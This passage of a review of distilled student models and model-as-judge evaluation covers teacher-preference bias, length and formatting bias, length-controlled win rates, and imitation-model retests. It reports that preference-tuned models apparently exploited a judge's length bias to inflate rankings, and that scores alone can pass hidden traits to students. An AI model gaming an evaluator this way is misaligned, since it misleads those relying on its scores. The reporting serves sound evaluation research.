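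- Some of the Qwen students' answers ran on into repeated or irrelevant text until they reached the length limit. This happened in none of the 200 answers with 1,000 training examples, 24 with 2,000 and 11 with 3,800, and the judges penalised it to different degrees.
- The team trained each student only once, and no dental expert had graded the answers.

The other judges' scores provide a rough check for a constant preference. On correctness, Claude gave the fully trained Granite student 0.880, well above the 0.730 that GPT gave, but two of the three judges unrelated to Claude and GPT gave higher scores, 0.927 and 0.950. Claude therefore wasn't exceptionally lenient towards a student of its relative. A lenient or strict judge can still favour certain students, but detecting this would require a second set of students with a different teacher.

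### Judges that learned from a teacher

The judge can also be a student, because developers often avoid the cost of a large proprietary judge by fine-tuning a small open model on its verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether such a judge also inherits a bias toward its teacher's text. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4's verdicts and written comments, and another on GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and comments for the same pairs of answers.

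The main test used pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had written the worse one, under instructions to stray off topic, include errors or leave things out, and another model had written the better one. Mistral picked the better answer 32.2% of the time before this training, 26.9% after training by GPT-3.5 and 18.2% after training by GPT-4. On ordinary comparisons labelled by people, the judge trained by GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the one trained by GPT-3.5, so it wasn't simply a worse judge.

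All three models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the flawed answers appealed to most judges. The test has no equally flawed answers from another model, so it can't show how much of that appeal was specific to GPT-4. The 8.7-point difference between the two trained judges is better evidence, because they started from the same model and saw the same answers.

Written comments alone passed on some of the preference. When the team kept only the training pairs where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose the same winner, the difference was still 5 points. In one example, GPT-4's comments praised depth and extensive citations, and the judge it trained later rewarded vivid, knowledgeable writing that was off topic. To counter this, the team filtered the verdicts and had a third model point out serious flaws in the answers. This raised accuracy on the deliberately flawed pairs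 to 39.1%, still below chance.

A small open judge that was trained on GPT-4's verdicts is therefore a related judge for any student of GPT-4, even if another organisation released it. However, Liu and colleagues tested only the teacher's own answers, and such a judge would presumably favour GPT-4 over its student.

There is similar evidence for judges that assess image descriptions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour two of its successors, one of which reused a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data. Here the relationship is reversed, since the older model judges its descendants.

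### Preferences that pass through scores alone

In all but the preference-training runs, the students could copy a teacher's style because they had read its text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) showed that a biased judge can also transmit behavioural traits through its choices between answers, even to a neutral student that sees none of the judge's writing. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether numerical scores are enough to transmit traits.

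The students, with between one and two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model given a hidden preference, for example by an instruction saying that it loved elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Training then made the student more likely to produce lists that scored above the average of eight attempts at the same prompt. A matching run changed only the judge's preference, from elephants to tigers.

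Kim and Choi measured the student's preference $B$ as the log-probability of the word "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in a set of questions about favourites. The transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

They repeated this with other animals, two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference and both kinds of list. Of 46 valid combinations, 17 showed transfer toward the judge's preference at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be false. In two combinations, they also replaced each judge's score with the average of both judges' scores. The transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much as before in other respects. This is good evidence that the differences between the judges' scores passed the preference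 to the students.

The shifts were small. A typical value of $S$, 0.035, means that the odds of one animal's name over the other differed by about 7% between the two runs, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. Judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers had a more visible effect. Transfer occurred in seven of the 12 combinations of this kind, though sometimes away from the judge's preference, and in four of those seven it was visible in the students' answers.

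The effect also seems to depend on a close match between judge and student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations where the judge came from a different model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges, some of them from the student's own family. Xwin-LM's student was a Llama model that learned from GPT-4's choices, so this hidden transfer is unlikely to explain its high scores. GPT-4's open preferences for certain kinds of answer could have shaped the student much more directly.

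## Experiments on length, formatting and tone

Model judges often give higher marks to answers that are longer, tidier or more confident, even when the content is no better. In recent tests, length has little effect on some judges and a large effect on others, while headings and lists still influence most of them. A statistical correction can estimate a model's score without its length advantage, but it may also remove credit that a fuller answer deserves. Style bias could explain why a teacher acting as judge rates its student's answers above its own, because training can make a style more pronounced in the student than in the teacher.

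### Changing one feature at a time

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the language mistakes of a person learning English. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. Two model judges and a crowd of online workers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 more carefully chosen annotators judged a sample. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

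| Version of the answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Chosen annotators | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, long | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |

GPT-4 rated the long answers with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones, which implies that it would choose the flawed answer about 65% of the time. It rated answers with major errors much lower, and those with bad grammar lower still. The chosen annotators instead rated answers with major errors below those with bad grammar. Crowdworkers rated even the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Their ratings of imitation models can also depend on style.

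The extra length in this experiment was not all padding. A 100-word answer can hold more information than a 50-word one, and the model judges were instructed to reward detail.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, instead edited the answers of one model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini grade them again on Arena-Hard. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, although the model that compressed them was told to keep every factual claim, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These edits differ in strength, since sarcasm affects the whole answer and a false statement only part of it. Still, a judge that graded mainly on accuracy probably wouldn't lower the score almost five times as much for compression as for a factual error.

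The team also asked four judges to grade style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across the models, the overall grade had a correlation of 0.999 with the style grade, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Because each judge gave all its own grades, a good overall impression could have raised the style grade, rather than good style raising the overall grade. Feuer and colleagues think an eight-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4 on this benchmark because of its style, which was to answer everything at length and with bland politeness.

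*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower grades to answers that included expressions of certainty or uncertainty, with a larger penalty for uncertainty. A student that has picked up its teacher's assured tone without its knowledge would avoid the penalty that a more candid model would receive.

### Whether newer judges are less biased

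Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so both versions were the model's rewrites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half. The judge models also picked wordy and vague answers more often than people did.

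Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length and formatting separately for five judges. One set of 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists. Another 50 pairs set an answer against an expanded version nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge should call both kinds of pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first version minus the share in which it chose the second:

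| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 points | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 points | +24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 points | −12 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 points | +44 points |
| GPT-4o | +10 points | −4 points |

With 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 14 points, so the length figures for Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with no bias. The markdown figures for the other four judges are far too large to be chance. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs preferred markdown only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs, so markdown being easier to read may not fully explain the judges' preference.

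*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of length. Padding answers slightly without changing their meaning raised seven judges' scores by 0.04 to 0.32 points out of ten. That can still matter in a close contest, since the three versions of GPT-4 that Xwin-LM's developers tested on MT-bench scored within 0.36 points of each other.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge). They take this as a sharp fall in length bias since 2023. But they used existing answers and did not hold the content fixed. If the better answers in their set were usually longer, even a fair judge would show a positive correlation, so it is hard to tell from a value near zero how biased a judge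 is.

Length bias has therefore probably shrunk in many judges, but not all. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that some judges that assess images and text together still strongly prefer wordier answers with the same meaning. There is less evidence that judges have stopped responding to presentation in general. The newest judges in these experiments date from early 2026.

Polished writing can also lead judges to overrate weak ideas. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote weakened versions of 600 research ideas in persuasive language. Four general-purpose judges scored the sound, plainly written idea above the weak, polished one only 55% of the time on average. Results ranged from 1% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one setting to 94% for a small Qwen model. Equal scores counted as failures, so guessing would not produce 50%. Telling the judges to watch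 out for style raised the average to only 57%. Even answers without content have scored highly on automatic benchmarks.

### Win rates at equal length

If a judge rewards length, testers can try to correct for this afterwards. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge in the version of AlpacaEval they corrected.

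The method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an already large difference adds little. The third term allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other, with $\gamma_x$ standing for how difficult the prompt is for the baseline.

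The calculation then has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model, fit the remaining coefficients to the judge's verdicts on the 805 prompts.
3. Set the length term to zero, work out the predicted chance of winning on each prompt, and average these chances.

Suppose a student's answers are as long as its teacher's on half of the prompts and 400 words longer on the other half. The standard deviation of the difference is then 200 words. The student wins 46% of the first group and 70% of the second, for a raw win rate of 58%. Leaving out the prompt term for simplicity:

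| Prompts | Extra length | Length feature | Raw win rate | Log-odds | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | None | tanh(0) = 0 | 46% | −0.16 | 46% |
| Second half | 400 words | tanh(2) = 0.96 | 70% | 0.85 | 46% |
| All | – | – | 58% | – | 46% |

The regression attributes the whole 1.01 difference in log-odds between the two groups to length, which makes $\phi$ about 1.05. Removing the length term lowers the second group to 46% as well, so the student is now behind its teacher instead of ahead.

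On the real leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo against itself. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they told it to be concise. Controlling for length changed these win rates to 51.6% and 41.9%, much closer to the 50% expected when a model is compared with itself.

The correction also changed how different models ranked. A preference-tuned Mistral model, which submitted the best of 16 answers, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for a GPT-4 entry, but its answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral model had 30.0% and the GPT-4 entry had 38.1%. Open models tuned on preferences lost the most places, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

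### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to Chatbot Arena, where people do the judging. The site normally estimates one strength for each model from all the votes. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters reward that feature. Each $z_k$ starts as

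$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

where $f$ is the amount of the feature in each answer. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for little in an answer of 500 and for a lot in an answer of 20. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

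A 58% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.323. If the winner's answers are 1.5 rescaled units longer on every prompt and otherwise similar in format, length adds 1.5 × 0.249 = 0.374 to the log-odds. Subtracting this leaves −0.051, which corresponds to a win rate of 48.7%. In the actual rankings, the adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

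AlpacaEval's correction fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while the Arena's uses the same one for all models. Two models with equally long answers therefore lose the same number of points on the Arena, even if one model's answers are full of useful detail and the other's are padded.

### Does a correction remove real merit?

Length and structure can be part of what makes an answer good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards. The lawyers tended to prefer the work written to a higher standard, which was usually longer. The team then produced new versions of the weaker work that were longer than the stronger work. From the lawyers' choices on these, the team estimated that about 66% of the original preference was associated with length. They warn against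 calling all of that bias, because careful legal work needs space to cover exceptions and details. Correcting for length could therefore remove most of a real difference between two such pieces.

The worked example above has the same problem. The student may have written 400 extra words on the prompts where it had more to contribute, and won 70% of them for that reason. The regression cannot distinguish this from padding. LMSYS acknowledges that its own analysis has this weakness because it relies on the answers models happened to write.

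One reply is that more capable models often write longer answers, but the length isn't what makes the answers good. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models with longer answers were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Yet GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Most of the extra text was headings, background and legal steps that nobody disputed.

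Soumik's pairs are more direct evidence, because their content was the same and most judges still had a strong preference. Some of what a correction removes must therefore be bias. Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker support than it seems, because Arena voters also reward length and chance could just barely explain the improvement.

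If a student still beats its teacher after scores are corrected for length, length is unlikely to explain the lead, although formatting or tone may. A lead that disappears might have come from padding or from useful detail, and the only way to tell is to check the content.

### How a student can outdo its teacher in style

A habit such as opening with a summary and continuing in bullet points recurs in thousands of the answers a student is trained on, whereas a particular fact may appear once. The student can learn the habit quickly and apply it to questions it can't answer. Li and colleagues' rewriting test suggests that judges respond to some of these habits.

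Plain copying would leave the student about as wordy and well formatted as its teacher. A student sampled at a low temperature could go further. If the teacher uses headings in a random 70% of its answers, the student may use them in nearly all of its own.

Training on a judge's choices, as Xwin-LM's developers did, can push the student much further. Suppose a student writes 64 answers to each prompt, averaging 300 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the judge always picks the longest. The winners will average about 420 words, and training on them will make the student's answers longer. Real judges also respond to content, so the increase would be smaller. But *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) points out that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality, so this kind of training tends to exploit the judge's format preferences.

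Ranking models can exaggerate slight preferences in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the human choices used to train four such models and found that people preferred an answer with jargon to one without it 54.4% of the time. On the team's rewritten pairs of answers, people slightly disliked the five features studied on average (a correlation of −0.12), but the trained models favoured them (+0.36). In *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a ranking model a marked preference for a format.

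A developer can also widen the gap by accident if they ask the teacher for detailed answers when collecting training text, then test the student against the teacher's ordinary answers. GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time when the only change was an instruction to be detailed. A student that had learned to write like the detailed version would start with part of that advantage, and might need it to make up for being less accurate.

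## Imitation models tested again by people and on benchmarks

In the best-known early test of imitation models, crowdworkers rated the students close to ChatGPT, but the students made little progress towards it on benchmarks with known answers. Later work has overturned some of that study's conclusions. Students that copy a strong teacher's written reasoning become much more accurate, and more training text can help them. But their explanations don't always improve with their answers. In a 2026 audit, a model distilled on medical exam questions answered more of them correctly but made more factual errors in its reasoning.

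### The Berkeley experiment

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained their own student models to test claims like those made for Alpaca and Vicuna. They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, and trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text. The largest part of that text was about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They varied the base model and the amount of text separately, so they could tell which mattered more.

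Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three people rated each pair and the majority decided. The team left out programming prompts, because crowdworkers couldn't check the answers reliably, and prompts that closely resembled the training text. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same prompts. Four benchmarks measured accuracy: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions), HumanEval (small programs that have to pass tests) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

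The crowd rated about 70% of the largest student's answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad mix of conversations didn't raise accuracy on any of the four benchmarks, and lowered it on some. Adding more text didn't improve accuracy, and the crowd's ratings levelled off early. A larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

Text aimed at a single task worked better. These are the results for LLaMA 13B, with summaries scored by how many words they share with a reference summary:

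| Training text | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT text for the same kind of task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself, for comparison | 31 | 39.9 |

Training LLaMA on about 6,000 questions and answers written by ChatGPT closed 7 of the 11 points between the two models on Natural Questions. The student still scored below its teacher on both question answering and summarization. Targeted text had a less consistent advantage over broad conversations for summaries. With the smaller LLaMA, targeted text gave a score of 29.2, compared with 28.7 for broad conversations.

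Answer format may explain some of the score changes on Natural Questions. The benchmark requires an exact match with a reference answer, and the prompt asked for one or two words. A student model trained on long conversational answers could lose points even when its answer contained the right fact, while one trained on short answers could gain points just by being brief. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks. Format matters less on MMLU, where they took the answer letter with the highest probability, and broad imitation brought no gain there either.

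They also pointed out that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions during its own training, which would exaggerate its lead. They tested only plain fine-tuning on collected text. Training a student on the teacher's preferences, as Xwin-LM's developers later did, might have achieved more.

### What the crowd and GPT-4 missed

The students had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before imitation training, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second ChatGPT answer matched the first only 83% of the time, so the student used lists almost as consistently with ChatGPT as ChatGPT did with itself. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% or 99% of the students'.

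In one example, the student and ChatGPT both answered a question about two machine-learning methods with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. A crowdworker without training in the subject would have had little chance of noticing the errors.

GPT-4 rated the students lower than the crowd did, as it had with Vicuna and WizardLM. If a related judge's bias were the main reason for the students' high ratings, GPT-4 should have rated them higher than the crowd did. Gudibande and colleagues write that GPT-4 had a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT than the crowd did. They show GPT-4's ratings only in charts, where the scales for answers rated equal or better stop at 40% or 50%, compared with 80% in the charts of the crowd's ratings.

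The real disagreement may be smaller than the charts suggest, because "equal or better" depends heavily on how often a judge declares a tie. In this invented example, the two judges differ by 25 points on that measure but by only 2.5 points on win rate:

| Judge | Student wins | Ties | Student loses | Equal or better | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 5% | 55% | 45% | 42.5% |

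If GPT-4 really was harsher, it may have caught errors that the crowd missed, or it may have favoured ChatGPT out of self-preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers both gave higher ratings to students with larger base models, and neither set of ratings showed that broad imitation had left accuracy flat or lower. Replacing a model judge with crowdworkers therefore avoids grading by a related model, but confident, well-organised mistakes can still earn high ratings. Gudibande and colleagues recommended using experts and much harder prompts.

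### A second retest in 2023

Imitation text did raise some benchmark scores in another experiment from the same year. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 12 different collections of text and tested every version in the same way. Five of the results show how far the measures can diverge. The last column is the AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as judge:

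| Training text | MMLU | GSM8K | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| Reasoning written by people | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0% |
| Alpaca's training text | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| Shared chatbot conversations | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

The version trained on people's written reasoning was by far the best of these at maths, yet it won only 6% of its comparisons. Replacing Alpaca's training answers with GPT-4's roughly tripled the win rate but raised the MMLU score by 1.9 points. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences correlated closely with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, which again suggests the judge was rewarding longer and more varied text.

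Training on shared conversations raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 7 points and nearly doubled its maths score, whereas the Berkeley team's student models gained nothing from similar text. On MMLU, the difference could come from the prompts. The Berkeley team put five sample questions in each prompt, while the later team included none, so fine-tuning may have helped LLaMA mainly by teaching it to follow the instructions. This wouldn't explain the gain in maths, where both teams supplied worked examples. The later team's conversations also included text from models other than ChatGPT. The claim that broad imitation never improves accuracy was probably too strong, although the same training lowered the score on questions in other languages from 43.2 to 30.5.

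Both studies found that the choice of base model matters. The Berkeley team compared different sizes, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues also trained four base models of about seven billion parameters on the same mixture of text. Average scores rose with the amount of text each model had been trained on before fine-tuning, from 22.2 for OPT to 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for Llama 2. Even when the best of all their models was chosen for each test, average performance was 87% of ChatGPT's.

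### Copying a teacher's reasoning

The Berkeley students learned mostly from ordinary chat answers and started from weak base models. Developers have since changed both. Microsoft's Orca, another 2023 student, learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, and later students learned from the much longer reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write before answering.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1. It used no reinforcement learning on the students, meaning that they didn't practise on problems and receive rewards for correct solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for four of them on AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming):

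| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

All three tests have answer keys, so the scores can't have come from a related model acting as judge. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 25.6 points higher on AIME than a model of the same size that had trained on problems for more than 10,000 steps without copying R1, so imitation had clearly given it more than a convincing style. But none of the six students matched R1 on any of the three tests.

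These gains fit the Berkeley finding that imitation works best on tasks the training text covers well, since R1's samples included a lot of maths, science and code. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9 to 9.3, but lost on GPQA Diamond, 33.8 to 49.9.

The Berkeley conclusion about the amount of training text holds up less well. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a curated set of about 1,000 long solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K model scored almost the same as DeepSeek's student on GPQA (60.1% against 59.6%) and came close on MATH, a set of competition problems of varying difficulty (87.0% against 91.4%). On AIME, the s1K model scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's student 83.3%. They answered 11 and 25 of the 30 questions correctly, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The two models started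 from slightly different versions of Qwen, but the result suggests that extra text matters most on the hardest problems.

The base model still matters a lot. Qwen models trained on the same small set scored from 42.6% on MATH with 1.5 billion parameters to 87.0% with 32 billion. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, by Hu, Lu and colleagues, also reports a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples. The examples probably teach a model to use knowledge it already has, since so few can't contain much that is new. Gudibande and colleagues described fine-tuning in general the same way.

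A large student model trained on plenty of good text can come very close to a frontier reasoning model on a single test. In *DeepDistill* (2025), a model with 72 billion parameters scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning alone, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, where the student scored 65.7% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%.

The line between style and substance is also less clear for reasoning than for chat. Stopping to check a calculation is part of how a model writes, but it can also lead to the right answer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student model used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases in about the same proportions as R1, and suggests that R1's way of writing is itself more effective. Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied how much distilled models rely on such copied patterns. Their student models performed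 comparably even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers, so part of the benefit may come from the form of the reasoning.

Students can also copy the form of a teacher's reasoning without using it well. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they fail to give a final answer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether DeepSeek's six students reason for longer on problems that take people longer. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the students' base models, and 0.34 for the students. The students were still more accurate than the instruction-tuned versions, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%. Their poorly matched effort seems to have made them less efficient but not less accurate on these tasks.

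A model judge's approval of training text is a poor guide to how accurate the student will be, and impressive text can even do harm. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a stronger model's polished solutions got higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions, but were often worse for training the small model. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* found that training on another model's chat answers, even a stronger model's, mostly left MMLU scores intact but often lowered maths scores. This pattern resembles the losses in the Berkeley experiment.

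### Better answers, worse explanations

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked a student model's reasoning as well as its final answers, which are usually all an answer key covers. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two explanations for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team fine-tuned the main student, Qwen3-8B, on only the explanations that reached the right answer, then tested it on 1,273 new questions.

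Training raised the student's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1% when it answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was counted. With one answer per question, accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 76.3%. The most common answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right answer had already been the original model's second most common. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing how often the model gave answers it was already giving, which doesn't require much new medical knowledge.

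The team then split one explanation per question into steps and had Kimi-K2.6, a model from a different company than the teacher or the student, check each step for factual errors. It flagged 30.6% of the student's steps before distillation and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. A step was flagged if any claim in it was false, so this doesn't mean that half of the student's claims were false. The student wrote fewer steps after distillation, but the number of flagged steps still rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 per question.

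Wrong final answers don't explain the increase, because the error rate also rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions where the explanations before and after distillation both reached the right answer. In one case, both versions chose the right option, but the distilled model confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. The distilled model used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before distillation, so its wording didn't warn readers about the added errors.

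Two clinical experts independently checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found errors in 22.8% of the original model's steps and 35.8% of the student's, and the other in 23.7% and 36.6%. Both gaps are about 13 points, compared with nearly 20 in Kimi's grading, so grading by Kimi may have inflated the effect. The experts rated the teacher's steps the most accurate by a wide margin. They gave the same label to 81.6% of the steps.

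#### Checks on style and method

The student wrote smooth prose where the original model often used numbered points, so a judge might have been reacting to the change in presentation. Jiang and colleagues had instructed Kimi to ignore tone and fluency, and they ran several further checks. Averaged by question, the main increase was 16.1 points. On the first 500 questions, they obtained these increases:

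| Check | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Original model's steps rewritten as prose, student's as numbered points | 18.6 points |
| Text split by sentences instead of the model's own steps | 13.4 points |
| Text split into blocks with a fixed number of words | 15.2 points |
| Judge not shown the correct answer | 14.2 points |
| Student retrained without explanations written to fit a known answer | 11.8 points |

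The last row concerns a flaw in the training text. When the teacher kept getting a question wrong, the team had shown it the right option and asked it to reason towards that answer. Only 4.3% of the explanations came from this method, but removing them cut the 16.0-point increase on the same questions by about a quarter. The rewriting check is less independent than it looks, because Kimi did the rewriting, confirmed that the meaning was unchanged and then judged the result.

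The other judges provide weaker support. GLM-4-32B's grades showed an increase of 14.3 points with an ordinary prompt and 7.7 points with a prompt to ignore tone, so tone may account for nearly half of the first figure. Confident wording seems to have counted against the student here, although it usually helps in preference tests. GLM and another small judge, Hunyuan-A13B, also gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all of those steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. The main evidence therefore comes from Kimi and the two clinicians, whose grades agree on the direction of the change.

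#### Where the effect appears

The team repeated the procedure with other students and other kinds of questions. Accuracy in this table is for one answer per question, and the error rates are Kimi's:

| Student and test | Accuracy before and after | Steps with errors before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical licensing questions | 72.9% → 76.3% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, same test | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
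| Qwen3-32B, same test | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same test | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, same test | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, a second medical test | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

Larger students had the same problem to a lesser degree. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy, improved in both respects. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised Qwen3-8B's majority-vote accuracy by only 4.1 points but did less damage, with errors in 41.1% of steps.

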